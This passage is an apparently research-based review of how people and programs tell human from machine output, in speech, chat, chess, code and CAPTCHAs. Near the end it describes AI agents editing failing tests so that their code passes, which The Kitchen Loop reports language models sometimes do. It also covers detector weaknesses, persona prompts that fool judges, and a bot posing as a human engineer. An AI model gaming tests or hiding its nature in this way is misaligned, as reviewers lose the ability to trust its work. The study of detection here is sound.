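The systems' main weakness was how they sounded. When people rated the recordings on 18 qualities, the systems came close to human speakers in logical coherence and in remembering what had been said, but did worse on rhythm, stress and emotional expression. They also lacked the "ums" and audible breaths of ordinary talk. Players most familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the least familiar. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues also found that AI experts were better than others at spotting machine answers, but familiarity made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's text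 chats.

A recording of a conversation includes every word of its transcript, so an ideal judge could do at least as well with the recording as with the text. The result fits this, but it doesn't prove that players identified the systems by voice, because the speech test differed from the text tests in other ways too. The players listened to recordings and asked no questions, many of the systems' instructions were much simpler than Jones and Bergen's persona prompt, and some of the human conversations came from existing speech collections. Li and colleagues did remove several other clues by discarding conversations in which a system revealed what it was, evening out the pauses and matching the volume of the two speakers. They also had speech software read out scripts, some adapted from real human dialogue. Players took these artificial conversations for human less often than real ones but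 more often than most of the nine systems, so the systems' voices were probably not their only fault. To measure the effect of the voice, other judges would have to read transcripts of the same recordings.

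## Statistical judges of moves and short texts

Testing a program on the same output that fooled people can show whether they missed evidence. If the program succeeds, the people had a readout failure, meaning the output contained evidence they didn't use. If the program also fails, the output may contain no evidence, or the program may be a poor judge too.

### Short answers about the same stories

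In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues made this comparison with the Strange Stories test, in which someone reads a story about, for example, a lie or a misunderstanding and explains in writing what a character was thinking. They collected human and GPT-5 answers to eight stories, kept only the correct ones, and made 120 pairs of one human and one machine answer to the same story. Each of 1,920 people judged one pair. Half were asked to pick the human answer and half the machine answer. Another 1,904 people did the same with answers from the older GPT-4.

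A judge who must choose between two answers may favour whichever comes first. The team therefore measured d′ ("d-prime"), which separates this habit from real discrimination. A hit is saying "first" when the target is first, and a false alarm is saying "first" when it is second. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A judge who says "first" 70 per cent of the time, wherever the target is, scores 0. A judge with 70 per cent hits and 30 per cent false alarms scores about 1.

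| Judge | Source of the machine answers | d′ when picking the machine | d′ when picking the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

A d′ of 0.27 means people correctly picked the human answer about 55 per cent of the time. GPT-5 was right about nine times in ten. Its d′ scores are close to the maximum, because the correction for the small number of verdicts on each pair limits d′ to about 2.6.

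A simple statistical model did about as well as GPT-5. It used twelve features, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition, and separated human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent accuracy and from GPT-4's with 98.3 per cent. The evidence in the answers therefore weakened only a little from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while people's scores dropped sharply.

Judges had mentioned these features when explaining their choices, so people can notice them. But many judges weighted them wrongly and still relied on length, which had helped identify GPT-4 because it wrote longer answers. GPT-5's answers were no longer unusually long, and the best clues were now their denser punctuation and lack of typing errors.

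The difference between the two tasks is also evidence of a readout failure. A judge who knows which answer is human also knows which is the machine's, so a judge should score the same on the same pairs whichever answer they have to find. But people did better when looking for the machine. GPT-4 treated longer answers as a sign of AI in one task and of a human in the other, which is why its second score is negative.

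The statistical model had an advantage over the human judges because it learned from labelled pairs, while each person saw only one pair and received no feedback. GPT-5 also had no instruction to write like a person. A prompt that asked for typing errors and lighter punctuation might have removed the statistical model's best clues.

GPT-5's explanations were a poor guide to its judgements. The features it cited usually did affect its choices, but sometimes in the opposite direction. For example, it cited greater detail as a sign of AI, but was more likely to judge detailed answers to be human. Anyone using GPT-5 as a detector could trust its verdicts on these answers more than its explanations.

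### Replies on social media

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judge with a classifier. They had nine openly available language models, most of them small, write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, with each reply imitating a particular user's style. They then trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on equal numbers of human and machine replies.

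When the models' prompts contained only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time. The researchers then added examples of the user's writing and related earlier posts, trained some models further, and chose the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies. The classifier was still right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, so the total variation distance for a single reply was at least 0.4. Pagan and colleagues contrast this result with *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), an experiment with human judges that they cite as evidence that people can mistake machine-written discussions for human ones.

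Their results only partly support their claim that emotional language is "the clearest marker of artificiality". A second classifier used countable features, and a toxicity score for rude or abusive language was among the most useful for nearly every model on all three platforms. A separate count of word categories found differences between machines and people in positive emotion, affection and optimism. On X, hashtags and emoji were also strong clues. After the improvements to the prompts and models, average word length became the most useful feature on every platform, and only three of the nine models still differed from people in any word category on X. Toxicity remained important, but its importance does not show whether the machines were more or less toxic than people.

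The design may also have made detection easier. The models had to reply in one sentence, whereas people could write as much as they liked, and the human replies answered different posts from the models' replies. A classifier could therefore pick up differences in length and subject that have little to do with whether a person or a model wrote the reply.

Replies that were harder to detect were also less similar to what the user had written. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Choosing among the 20 candidates by closeness in meaning gave the same reply as choosing by human-looking style only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. Making a model's replies sound more human can therefore make them less accurate as predictions of what a particular person would say.

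Adding a description of the user barely affected detection, and sometimes made it easier. But with human interrogators, a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. So a persona may change how people interpret a text without removing the statistical traces of its source.

### Chatbots as judges

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more directly in *Inverse Turing Bench*. They gave programs 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats and asked which conversation in each pair was with the human witness.

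| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| The original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models. It was right on 89 per cent of pairs. On single conversations it was right 77 per cent of the time, so the total variation distance was at least 0.55. The transcripts that fooled so many interrogators therefore contained plenty of evidence. Because of the persona, people missed this evidence and chatbots largely did too, but the persona made little difference to GPTZero, which ignores the character the witness is playing.

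GPTZero identified the keyword program ELIZA in only 59 per cent of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so in every pair. ELIZA's replies are obviously mechanical but lack the statistical patterns of a language model. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models more than machines in general. They also warn that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on similar output.

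In October 2026, the news article *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that seven chatbots had identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Its source is probably *When machines judge humanness*, in which seven chatbots put up to ten questions each to hidden participants and identified an AI in only three tests. That study counts 238 tests, some of them with human participants. The 98 are probably the tests with an AI participant, since seven judges questioning seven chatbots under two kinds of instructions would make 98 tests.

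The result holds for those chatbots but is weak evidence about current ones, because the judges included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.5, which were well over a year old by the time of the news report. They also judged one participant at a time, so they could call almost everyone human. On average they gave people a 78 per cent chance of being human and AI participants an 88 per cent chance. They therefore responded to a real difference but interpreted it backwards, as interrogators did with GPT-4.5.

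Earlier chatbots also had trouble telling humans from machines. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human readers all did worse than chance on transcripts of Turing tests. In the speech experiment by Li and colleagues, nine AI judges averaged 45 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for people, and several of the AI judges labelled most conversations as human. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPT-3.5 was right on 40 per cent of pairs and GPT-4 on 48 per cent, far below the newest models.

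### Predicting a player's next move

A statistical judge of chess needs a way to predict which moves people would play. The Maia programs learn to do this from millions of online games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest, Maia-3. It receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings, and represents the board as 64 separate squares. Its network learns how relevant each square is to every other. For example, it links a rook's square to the squares a rook's move away. It then scores each possible move as a pair of starting and landing squares and converts the scores into probabilities.

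*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) looks further back, using the last 20 moves along with the game's time limit and the player's remaining time. The usual measure of such programs is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move the person played.

| Program | What it sees besides the position and ratings | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Nothing | 51.6% |
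| Maia-2 | Nothing | 52.0% |
| Allie | Earlier moves | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | The seven previous positions | 57.1% |
| Otter | The last 20 moves, time limit and clock | 55.2% |

Otter's figure comes from slower games than the others, so it isn't directly comparable. Kumar S's own comparisons are more informative: adding the earlier moves to a version given only the position raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.4. People's choices evidently depend on what has happened in the game and how rushed they are, and a judge who sees only isolated positions lacks this evidence.

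A program can match human moves with high accuracy without playing like a person. Suppose that 60 per cent of people capture a pawn in some position and 40 per cent retreat. A program that always captures will match 60 per cent of them. A program that captures 60 per cent of the time, as people do, will match only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The second program imitates people perfectly on this move but has lower accuracy. Over ten such positions, the first program would choose the popular move every time, which a person would do in about 1 case in 165.

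Even a program that matches the proportions of human choices on every move can fail over a whole game. Suppose half of all players always attack in a certain kind of position and the other half always defend. A program that attacks half the time, at random, cannot be told apart from them by a single move. Over two such positions, each person makes the same choice twice, but half the time the program attacks once and defends once. A judge who sees both moves can therefore identify the program in half of all cases without mistaking any person for a program.

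Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, found a case where accuracy fell while a measure of style improved. They adapted the chess program Maia-2 to the games of 16 leading players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. When they let the program search ahead before moving, its move-matching accuracy fell from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent, but its overall mix of moves came closer to the player's. The average distance between the two mixes fell from 0.141 to 0.101, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

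That is still far from the real players, whose own games differed from one another by only 0.046 on average. It is also no better than the distance of 0.101 between the two most similar players. The measure is coarse because it reduces each move to one of 225 cells on a map. By the data processing inequality, this reduction can hide differences, so a smaller distance on the map doesn't prove that the play became more alike. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search may simply have smoothed out the mix of moves. The program also chose each move in a position from a real game, so it never had to play a whole game in the player's style.

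Maia-3 predicts moves without searching ahead, which works for most players but less well for the strongest. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, gave a smaller version of Maia-3 an engine's assessments of its 16 most likely moves and trained a second network to revise its predictions. Accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent for fast games by players rated above 3000. The engine's assessments helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw that the player had seen and avoided.

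### Detecting help from an engine

Detecting cheating is harder than telling whether a player is human, because the suspect is a person who may have used an engine for only some moves. The number of moves that match an engine's must also be compared with the right baseline, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan and his collaborators developed models that adjust the baseline for the difficulty of the positions and the player's strength. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) describes these as models of fallible choice.

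The method begins with a strong engine's assessment of the legal moves in each position. A statistical model then estimates how players of a given rating choose among moves of those values. Better moves are more likely, and two numbers fitted to real games describe how well players notice small differences and how reliably they avoid large mistakes. For each position *i*, the model gives the probability pᵢ that an honest player of that rating would choose the engine's favourite move. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of matches, and the final step measures how far the player exceeded it:

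z = (matches − Σ pᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

The bottom line of the formula is the standard deviation, or the normal amount of luck, if the moves are independent.

Suppose a player made 200 moves and matched the engine on 125. In 120 of the positions the best move was fairly easy, and someone of his rating would find it 70 per cent of the time. In the other 80 it was hard, and he would find it 20 per cent of the time. The expected number of matches is therefore 84 + 16 = 100, with a standard deviation of about 6.2, so his result is about 4.1 standard deviations above expectation. An honest player would do this well about once in 40,000 attempts. If 180 positions had been easy and only 20 hard, the expected number would have been 130, and his 125 matches would be unremarkable.

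A score that honest players reach once in 40,000 tests is not conclusive on a site as large as Chess.com, which has about 200 million members. If the site tested 200 moves from each of them, about 5,000 honest players would score that high.

The model must also be trained on human games, and these are rare at the top of the online rankings. Carlson found that accounts labelled as engines or flagged by the site for breaking its rules supplied 76 to 98 per cent of the Lichess data above a rating of 3000. There were almost no such accounts among club players. A model of elite human play that included these accounts would greatly overestimate how often humans play engine moves, so a cheat could look normal.

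Brief help is hard to detect and valuable to the player. Keren measured its value in games between two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500. White scored an average of 0.51 points per game without help, 0.71 with one well-chosen move from a full-strength engine, and 0.82 with two. These gains are equivalent to about 140 and 255 rating points. Games between people might give different results, since a weakened engine makes different mistakes than people do.

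Two assisted moves in a 40-move game raise the rate of engine matches by at most five percentage points. By the earlier calculation, a judge who only counts matches would need about 27 games to detect a gap of that size reliably. A judge who also considered how hard the moves were to find, or how much they gained, might need fewer.

### Recognising a player from the moves

Moves can also reveal which person is playing. Identifying people by their style is called stylometry, and scholars also use it to work out who wrote anonymous texts. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which McIlroy-Young and colleagues reliably identified individual players from a few games. The study's program turns a player's games into a list of numbers, and new games by the same player should produce a similar list.

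The map of moves used by Sogliuzzo and colleagues could also be used to distinguish players. The distance between two sets of games was at most 0.069 when the same player had played both, and at least 0.101 when the players were different. Some of the difference between players may come from when they played, since fashions in openings change and players from similar eras tended to be closer together.

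A single move is very weak evidence of who played it. When Carlson added a description of the individual's style to the program for elite players, accuracy rose by only another 0.2 percentage points. Small preferences can still identify someone because they recur within and across games.

A program could therefore pass as an average club player and still fail to imitate a particular one. Stylometry can also help detect cheating. Keren suggests comparing suspicious play with a model of the player's own past moves as well as with a model of people in general. A sudden change may mean the player is using an engine, but it could also mean that someone else is using the account or that the player has learned a new opening.

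### Language models that imitate one another

The Generalized Turing Test, the game in which Claude judged Gemini's imitation of it, involves no people. Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 games among nine models, each judging imitations of itself. A model's fooling score is the share of games in which other models mistook its imitation for the real thing, and its distinguishing score is its accuracy as a judge. Its overall Turing Score is the average of the two.

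| Model | Fooling | Distinguishing | Turing Score | Rank on a general ability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 7 |
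| Qwen3 32B | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 9 |

The last column comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many standard tests. It ranks the models in almost the same order as the Turing Score, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two halves of the Turing Score correlate less strongly with the index, at 0.73 for fooling and 0.78 for distinguishing. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator by a wide margin but hardly better than chance as a judge, so its place near the top of the Turing Score ranking depends on averaging two different skills.

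Almost any demanding task might rank these models in a similar order, since there are only nine and they range from a small one to some of the strongest of early 2026. More surprisingly, the game has no fixed questions. The judge makes them up, so a stronger judge sets a harder test. The weakness is that an imitator can also pass because its judge is poor. Gemini's imitation nearly always succeeded when Ministral 8B was the judge.

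The judges relied heavily on questions about style and identity. Of the 2,817 games whose questions the researchers could classify, 88.5 per cent included at least one question about things like the model's name, formatting habits or rules, and 62.6 per cent included at least one about mathematics, science, logic or facts. When the researchers banned questions about identity and style in games among the three leading models, most results stayed about the same, but some changed, especially when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge.

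In another version, the imitator could talk to the target model before the game. This made Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus 4.6 almost impossible to detect, but its imitation of Mistral Large got worse. Mitropolsky and colleagues suspect that an imitator sometimes copies and exaggerates quirks of the one conversation it has seen.

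## Who wrote this program: readers, classifiers and accepted patches

Code has to run, which removes many differences that would show in prose. A misspelt keyword or missing bracket can stop a program, so people and machines must follow the same strict rules. The author still has many choices. The two Python functions below both count the words in a text that are longer than a given number of characters.

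```python
def longw(s, n):
    return len([w for w in s.split() if len(w) > n])
```

```python
def count_long_words(text, limit):
    """Count the words longer than the limit."""
    count = 0
    for word in text.split():
        if len(word) > limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The two functions always return the same number. A judge who could only run them would face an encoding failure and could not tell them apart, because the total variation distance between their results is zero. A judge who reads them sees different names and layout, and a comment in only one. The methods also differ, since the first function lists the long words and takes the list's length, while the second counts them one by one. Ten such choices, each between two equally common options, could carry up to 10 bits of information without changing what the program does.

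### Programmers and teachers as judges

Professional programmers seem to make little use of this evidence. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, tested 44 developers with three to five years' experience. Each saw 20 Python or Java functions without comments. Half came from real projects, and ChatGPT wrote the other half from descriptions of human-written functions. The developers correctly identified 58 per cent of the human functions and 41 per cent of ChatGPT's, a detectability of 0.50.

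Most of them cited coding style or the logic of the code, and a few admitted to guessing. Some of their cues were sound. One developer thought that ChatGPT chose long variable names and people preferred short ones. Xu and colleagues inspected 200 pairs of functions and found that ChatGPT nearly always used informative names, while people more often abbreviated them, for example writing "s_id" for "submission_id".

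A classifier trained on a large collection of such pairs was right about 97 per cent of the time on Python functions without comments and 96 per cent on Java. The developers therefore missed clues that were present in the code, although the classifier may have detected more than differences in style. ChatGPT saw only a short description, whereas the human author knew the whole project. ChatGPT's Python functions averaged 8 lines, compared with 14 for people's, and in about one case in seven it left a template for someone else to complete. A model that could read the whole project might not leave these clues.

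Teachers did better with students' code. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 solutions to assignments from introductory courses and were right 69 per cent of the time. They looked for a professional style and a consistent level of skill, and those with more experience were more accurate. These cues work because the students are beginners, and they would not help with code written by professionals. The false positive rate was 22 per cent, too high for accusing students of cheating.

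A finished program also doesn't show how its author wrote it. In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) showed 71 people animated recordings of code being written, half from real students and half from simulated ones. Such a recording would normally expose a language model. With a plain prompt, one solved the main task in about six steps and never went from writing code to debugging it, which students do constantly.

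BEAGLE is a system that makes a language model simulate a student struggling to program. A statistical model fitted to students' logs determines when the language model plans, writes or debugs. BEAGLE also blocks the language model's knowledge of some concepts and sometimes hides error messages. One part of the system makes a plan and another carries it out without correcting its flaws. Judges who had to tell real recordings from simulated ones were right in 52.8 per cent of 852 verdicts. They recognised 62 per cent of the real recordings but only 43 per cent of the simulated ones, and professionals did no better than beginners.

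Wang and colleagues suggest that the recordings set this limit, which would make it an encoding failure. The experiment doesn't establish that, because no trained classifier judged the same recordings. The team did measure that the simulated students still divided their time between writing, debugging and checking somewhat differently from real ones.

### Detectors on familiar and unfamiliar code

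Classifiers do very well on code that resembles their training data. *SIEVE* (2026), a tool for collecting code from the hosting site GitHub, includes a detector of machine-written code. In a test where the machine-written snippets came from the same models as those in its training data, the detector caught 97 per cent of them, and about 93 per cent of the snippets it flagged were machine-written. The test doesn't show how the detector would do on code from other models.

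*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with two million snippets, 77 models and nine programming languages. In one task, detectors trained on solutions to programming puzzles in three languages were tested on other languages and other kinds of code. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines how often the label is correct when it is assigned with the share of snippets that should receive it and do. Macro F1 is the average of F1 over the labels.

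| Test code | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Puzzles, familiar languages | 0.63 |
| Puzzles, new languages | 0.42 |
| Other code, familiar languages | 0.20 |
| Other code, new languages | 0.21 |

Random guessing would score about 0.46 on the whole test, and every detector the team trained scored lower. Six of the simpler ones scored exactly 0.18, the score from giving every snippet the rarer label. The snippets that all the detectors misclassified were human code labelled as machine-written. Puzzle solutions are usually terse, whereas research code is full of explanatory comments, so a detector trained only on puzzle solutions can treat such comments as a sign of machine authorship.

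A contest based on similar data, SemEval-2026 Task 13, exposed other weaknesses. The detector that Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) describe in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* scored only 0.48 at the usual threshold, but 0.70 when they labelled code as machine-written only if the detector was completely confident. Its scores therefore separated human from machine code better than the usual threshold showed. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a detector that recognised only 76 per cent of human code and labelled the rest as machine-written. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports that machine-written snippets in the training data often began with a stray line naming the language, such as "python". A detector that relies on this line will miss machine code if the user deletes the line.

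*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) shows that detectors transfer badly, but not that they become outdated. Djire tested two specialised detectors on solutions to 18 problems by people and seven AI tools, and both labelled almost everything as machine-written. Djire blames changes in the models, but the seven tools included ChatGPT, which one of the detectors, GPTSniffer, was designed to detect. A change in the type of code is a likelier cause, since GPTSniffer was right about 95 per cent of the time when Xu and colleagues retrained it on their own functions.

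*MultiAIGCD* (2025) provides better evidence about new models. It left one model at a time out of the training data, then tested the detectors on that model's code. The detectors did best on GPT-4o, with an F1 score of up to 0.92, and worst on Llama and o3-mini.

Short snippets are harder to classify. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) reports that detection improved as programs got longer, which is expected if each line adds evidence. *AICD Bench* excludes snippets of fewer than six lines, so its already low scores don't cover the hardest cases.

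Reformatting code removes only some of the evidence of who wrote it. *Between Lines of Code* (2024) found that machine and human code differed especially in whitespace, which an automatic formatter can standardise. Yet in *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024), running every snippet through the same formatter lowered accuracy only slightly. Deleting comments lowered the performance of Xu and colleagues' classifier by about two percentage points in Python and less than one in Java. Neither step changes the names used in the code or the author's choice of method.

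Code can even be used to identify its author, as chess moves can. *Discriminating Human-authored from ChatGPT-Generated Code Via Discernable Feature Analysis* (2023) cites a study in which a classifier picked the right programmer out of 250 with up to 98 per cent accuracy. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), another classifier picked the right language model out of five 95 per cent of the time. Orel and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify the family a model belongs to, such as Llama or Gemini. The average macro F1 was only 0.15 for models that the detectors had trained on and 0.05 for new members of the same families, about the same as guessing.

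### The patches of Luc Esape

A reviewer on a software project normally decides whether to accept code, not who wrote it. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team took advantage of this. Their program, Repairnator, watched open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. When a project's automatic tests failed, it looked for a patch, a small code change that would make them pass. If a team member thought the patch looked like a human fix, she sent it to the project under the name of Luc Esape, an invented software engineer with a profile picture.

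The team used the disguise because earlier research had found that developers accept contributions from bots less readily than identical ones from people. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team later disclosed Luc's real identity on each proposal.

In the first half of 2018 Repairnator analysed 6,173 failures and generated 102 patches. The team proposed 12 of them, and developers accepted five. On 12 January a project's tests failed at about 12.30 pm, and Repairnator had a patch by 1.18 pm. The developer accepted it at 2.10 pm and wrote, "Weird, I thought I already fixed this".

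Monperrus and colleagues compare the arrangement to a Turing test, but nobody asked the reviewers whether a person or a program had written the patches, and they had no reason to wonder. The team sent no human patches under the same name, so there is no human acceptance rate to compare with Repairnator's five out of 12. A person had also chosen those 12 partly because they looked human. The acceptances show that Repairnator could produce useful patches before the projects' own developers did, but they are very weak evidence that the patches were indistinguishable from human ones.

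The patches also left little room for style. One of the five, for the Ditto project, made a single statement run only if a condition held. Many programmers would have written much the same lines, so even a suspicious reader might have found no clue to who wrote them.

Some of Repairnator's seven unsuccessful patches got no answer. For others, the project's owner asked for more changes, which Repairnator could not make. Such a request works like an interrogator's follow-up question. At Ditto, a developer pointed out that contributors had to sign a licence agreement, and the team realised that a bot could not sign one.

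The disguise might matter less today. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four code snippets with randomly assigned labels. A label saying the author had used AI did not bias their ratings of the code or its author, but the author's stated seniority did. The paper also cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which engineers rejected patches more often when a label said a machine had written them. In a third study, at a large company, only engineers who hadn't adopted AI penalised its use. These experiments measure attitudes to a label and don't test whether reviewers can recognise machine-written code without one.

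Acceptance is imperfect evidence even of quality. Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked programmers to assess assertions, which state what should be true at a given point in a program. They judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. Often no person judges the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated proposals on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest.

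### Code with several authors

A program wrote Luc Esape's patches, although a person selected them. The authorship of much recent code is less clear. A developer may describe a function, accept a model's draft, rename the variables and ask the model to fix a bug. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (2026) argues that a single label, human or machine, doesn't fit a whole snippet of such code, and offers a dataset for detecting authorship line by line. Line-by-line labels work if people and models wrote different lines, but not if a person corrected a line that a model wrote.

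Existing detectors do poorly on hybrid code, which a person has begun and a model has completed or rewritten. When Orel and colleagues tested their best detector on such code, it labelled 58 per cent as machine-written and only 39 per cent as hybrid.

Mixed authorship also makes it hard to find human code for comparison. *SIEVE* takes its human examples from projects created after January 2024, when AI assistants were already in use. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) notes that machine-written code commonly ends up in changes signed only by people. Some of *SIEVE*'s "human" examples are therefore probably machine-written, and a detector that correctly identified them would be marked wrong. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) takes human examples from before each project's first known use of AI. This reduces the problem, but old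 code follows older conventions, so a classifier may learn to tell old code from new.

How to define "human-written" depends on why someone asks. A teacher mainly wants to know whether the student understands the code. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an automated oral examination on programs that students have submitted. One student's files showed strong signs of machine style, including the same pattern repeated in four places, but the student explained them well, scored 92 and got credit for authorship. Another could not explain the command that ended a loop in their script, and then said they hadn't written that line. The examination provides more evidence than the code alone, but it tests understanding, and a student can learn to explain a program that a model wrote.

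A company may care less about whether a person typed the code than about whether someone has checked it and will take responsibility for it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing AI-written changes. The respondents wanted closer links between the code, the person who had checked it and the duty to maintain it.

### What else the author would do

*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) proposes disregarding authorship and making tests strict enough that people can trust any code that passes. It calls such tests a Turing test for code. This is a sensible way to find out whether a program works, since running it gives more direct evidence than its style does. But a test covers only the behaviour that someone thought to check. The word-counting function could return the right number every time and also send a copy of the text to a stranger. A test of the number alone would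 miss this, while a careful reader might notice it.

Even a judge who could check a program perfectly would learn little about its author's conduct elsewhere. Suppose two AI agents submit the same one-line fix. One found the fault, while the other first tried to change the failing test and fixed the code only because it lacked permission to edit the test. A judge who sees only the code can't tell which agent tried to cheat. *The Kitchen Loop* reports that language models sometimes modify a test to pass it. Training a model to use shorter names and fewer comments might make its code look more human, but would not discourage it from changing tests. Some bad habits do show in code (a later section covers models trained on insecure code), but to catch the second agent, a judge would need a record of the changes it attempted.

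## CAPTCHAs and survey checks as tests in daily use

Most of the judges described so far were participants in experiments. In daily use, the judge is usually a program that has a few seconds to decide whether a visitor may open an account, cast a vote or fill in a survey. The best-known test of this kind is the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

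### The bet behind the CAPTCHA

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues tell this story in *CAPTCHA* (2003) to show why websites need a program that can set and mark a test that most people pass and current programs fail. Yahoo! protected its free email accounts with one of their designs, in which visitors had to read a distorted word.

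Von Ahn and colleagues formally define a CAPTCHA using three numbers. In a (0.9, 0.8, 0.1)-CAPTCHA, for example, at least 90 per cent of people must each pass more than 80 per cent of the time, and anyone with a program that passes more than 10 per cent of the time must be able to use it to solve a hard AI problem. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and AI researchers agree that writing one would be difficult. The definition can't rule out a program that passes, because von Ahn and colleagues regard the human brain as one.

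Von Ahn and colleagues described CAPTCHAs as a win-win. Either the test keeps working and websites can tell people from machines, or someone writes a program that passes it and solves a useful AI problem. The second benefit requires the test's code to be public, with only its random choices hidden. They give the example of a test that draws its questions from a secret book. Anyone who got hold of the book could pass without advancing AI.

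A modest gap between the pass rates of people and programs is enough, because a site can repeat the test. If people pass 90 per cent of the time and programs 10 per cent, a site that requires two passes out of three will admit 97 per cent of people and 3 per cent of programs.

The bet depends on attackers needing a program, but many pay people to solve the puzzles instead, which contributes nothing to AI. It also depends on a steady supply of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Von Ahn and colleagues knew that many AI researchers expected every hard problem to be solved eventually. They replied that designers could then switch to another problem, because a CAPTCHA has to resist attack only for the short time a visitor has to answer it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years.

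### How often people and machines pass

By 2023 machines had caught up with people on the puzzles that websites commonly used. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) had 1,400 people solve ten CAPTCHAs each and compared their results with the best published results for bots. The table compares some of these figures with benchmarks from two later papers, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) and *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). For detectability, a pass counts as a verdict of "human".

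| Puzzle | People who pass | Best machine | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA image grid, 2023 | 81% | 85% | 0.48 |
| hCaptcha images, 2023 | 71–81% | 98% | about 0.4 |
| Puzzles designed to stop AI agents, February 2026 | 98.8% | 5.9% | 0.96 |
| Twenty types of puzzle, September 2026 | 94.1% | 71.7% | 0.61 |

A detectability of 0.4 means a site would have done better to admit only the visitors who failed. The comparison is rough because the bots' results came from earlier studies that used different puzzles. Bots were also faster at most types of puzzle. For example, they read distorted text in under a second, while people took 9 to 15 seconds.

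*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reports a program that solved 100 per cent of Google's image grids, where earlier programs had solved 68 to 71 per cent. That figure must include successes after repeated attempts, since in one set-up the program went through a median of 13 challenges before it passed. But the paper found no significant difference in how many challenges people and the program needed.

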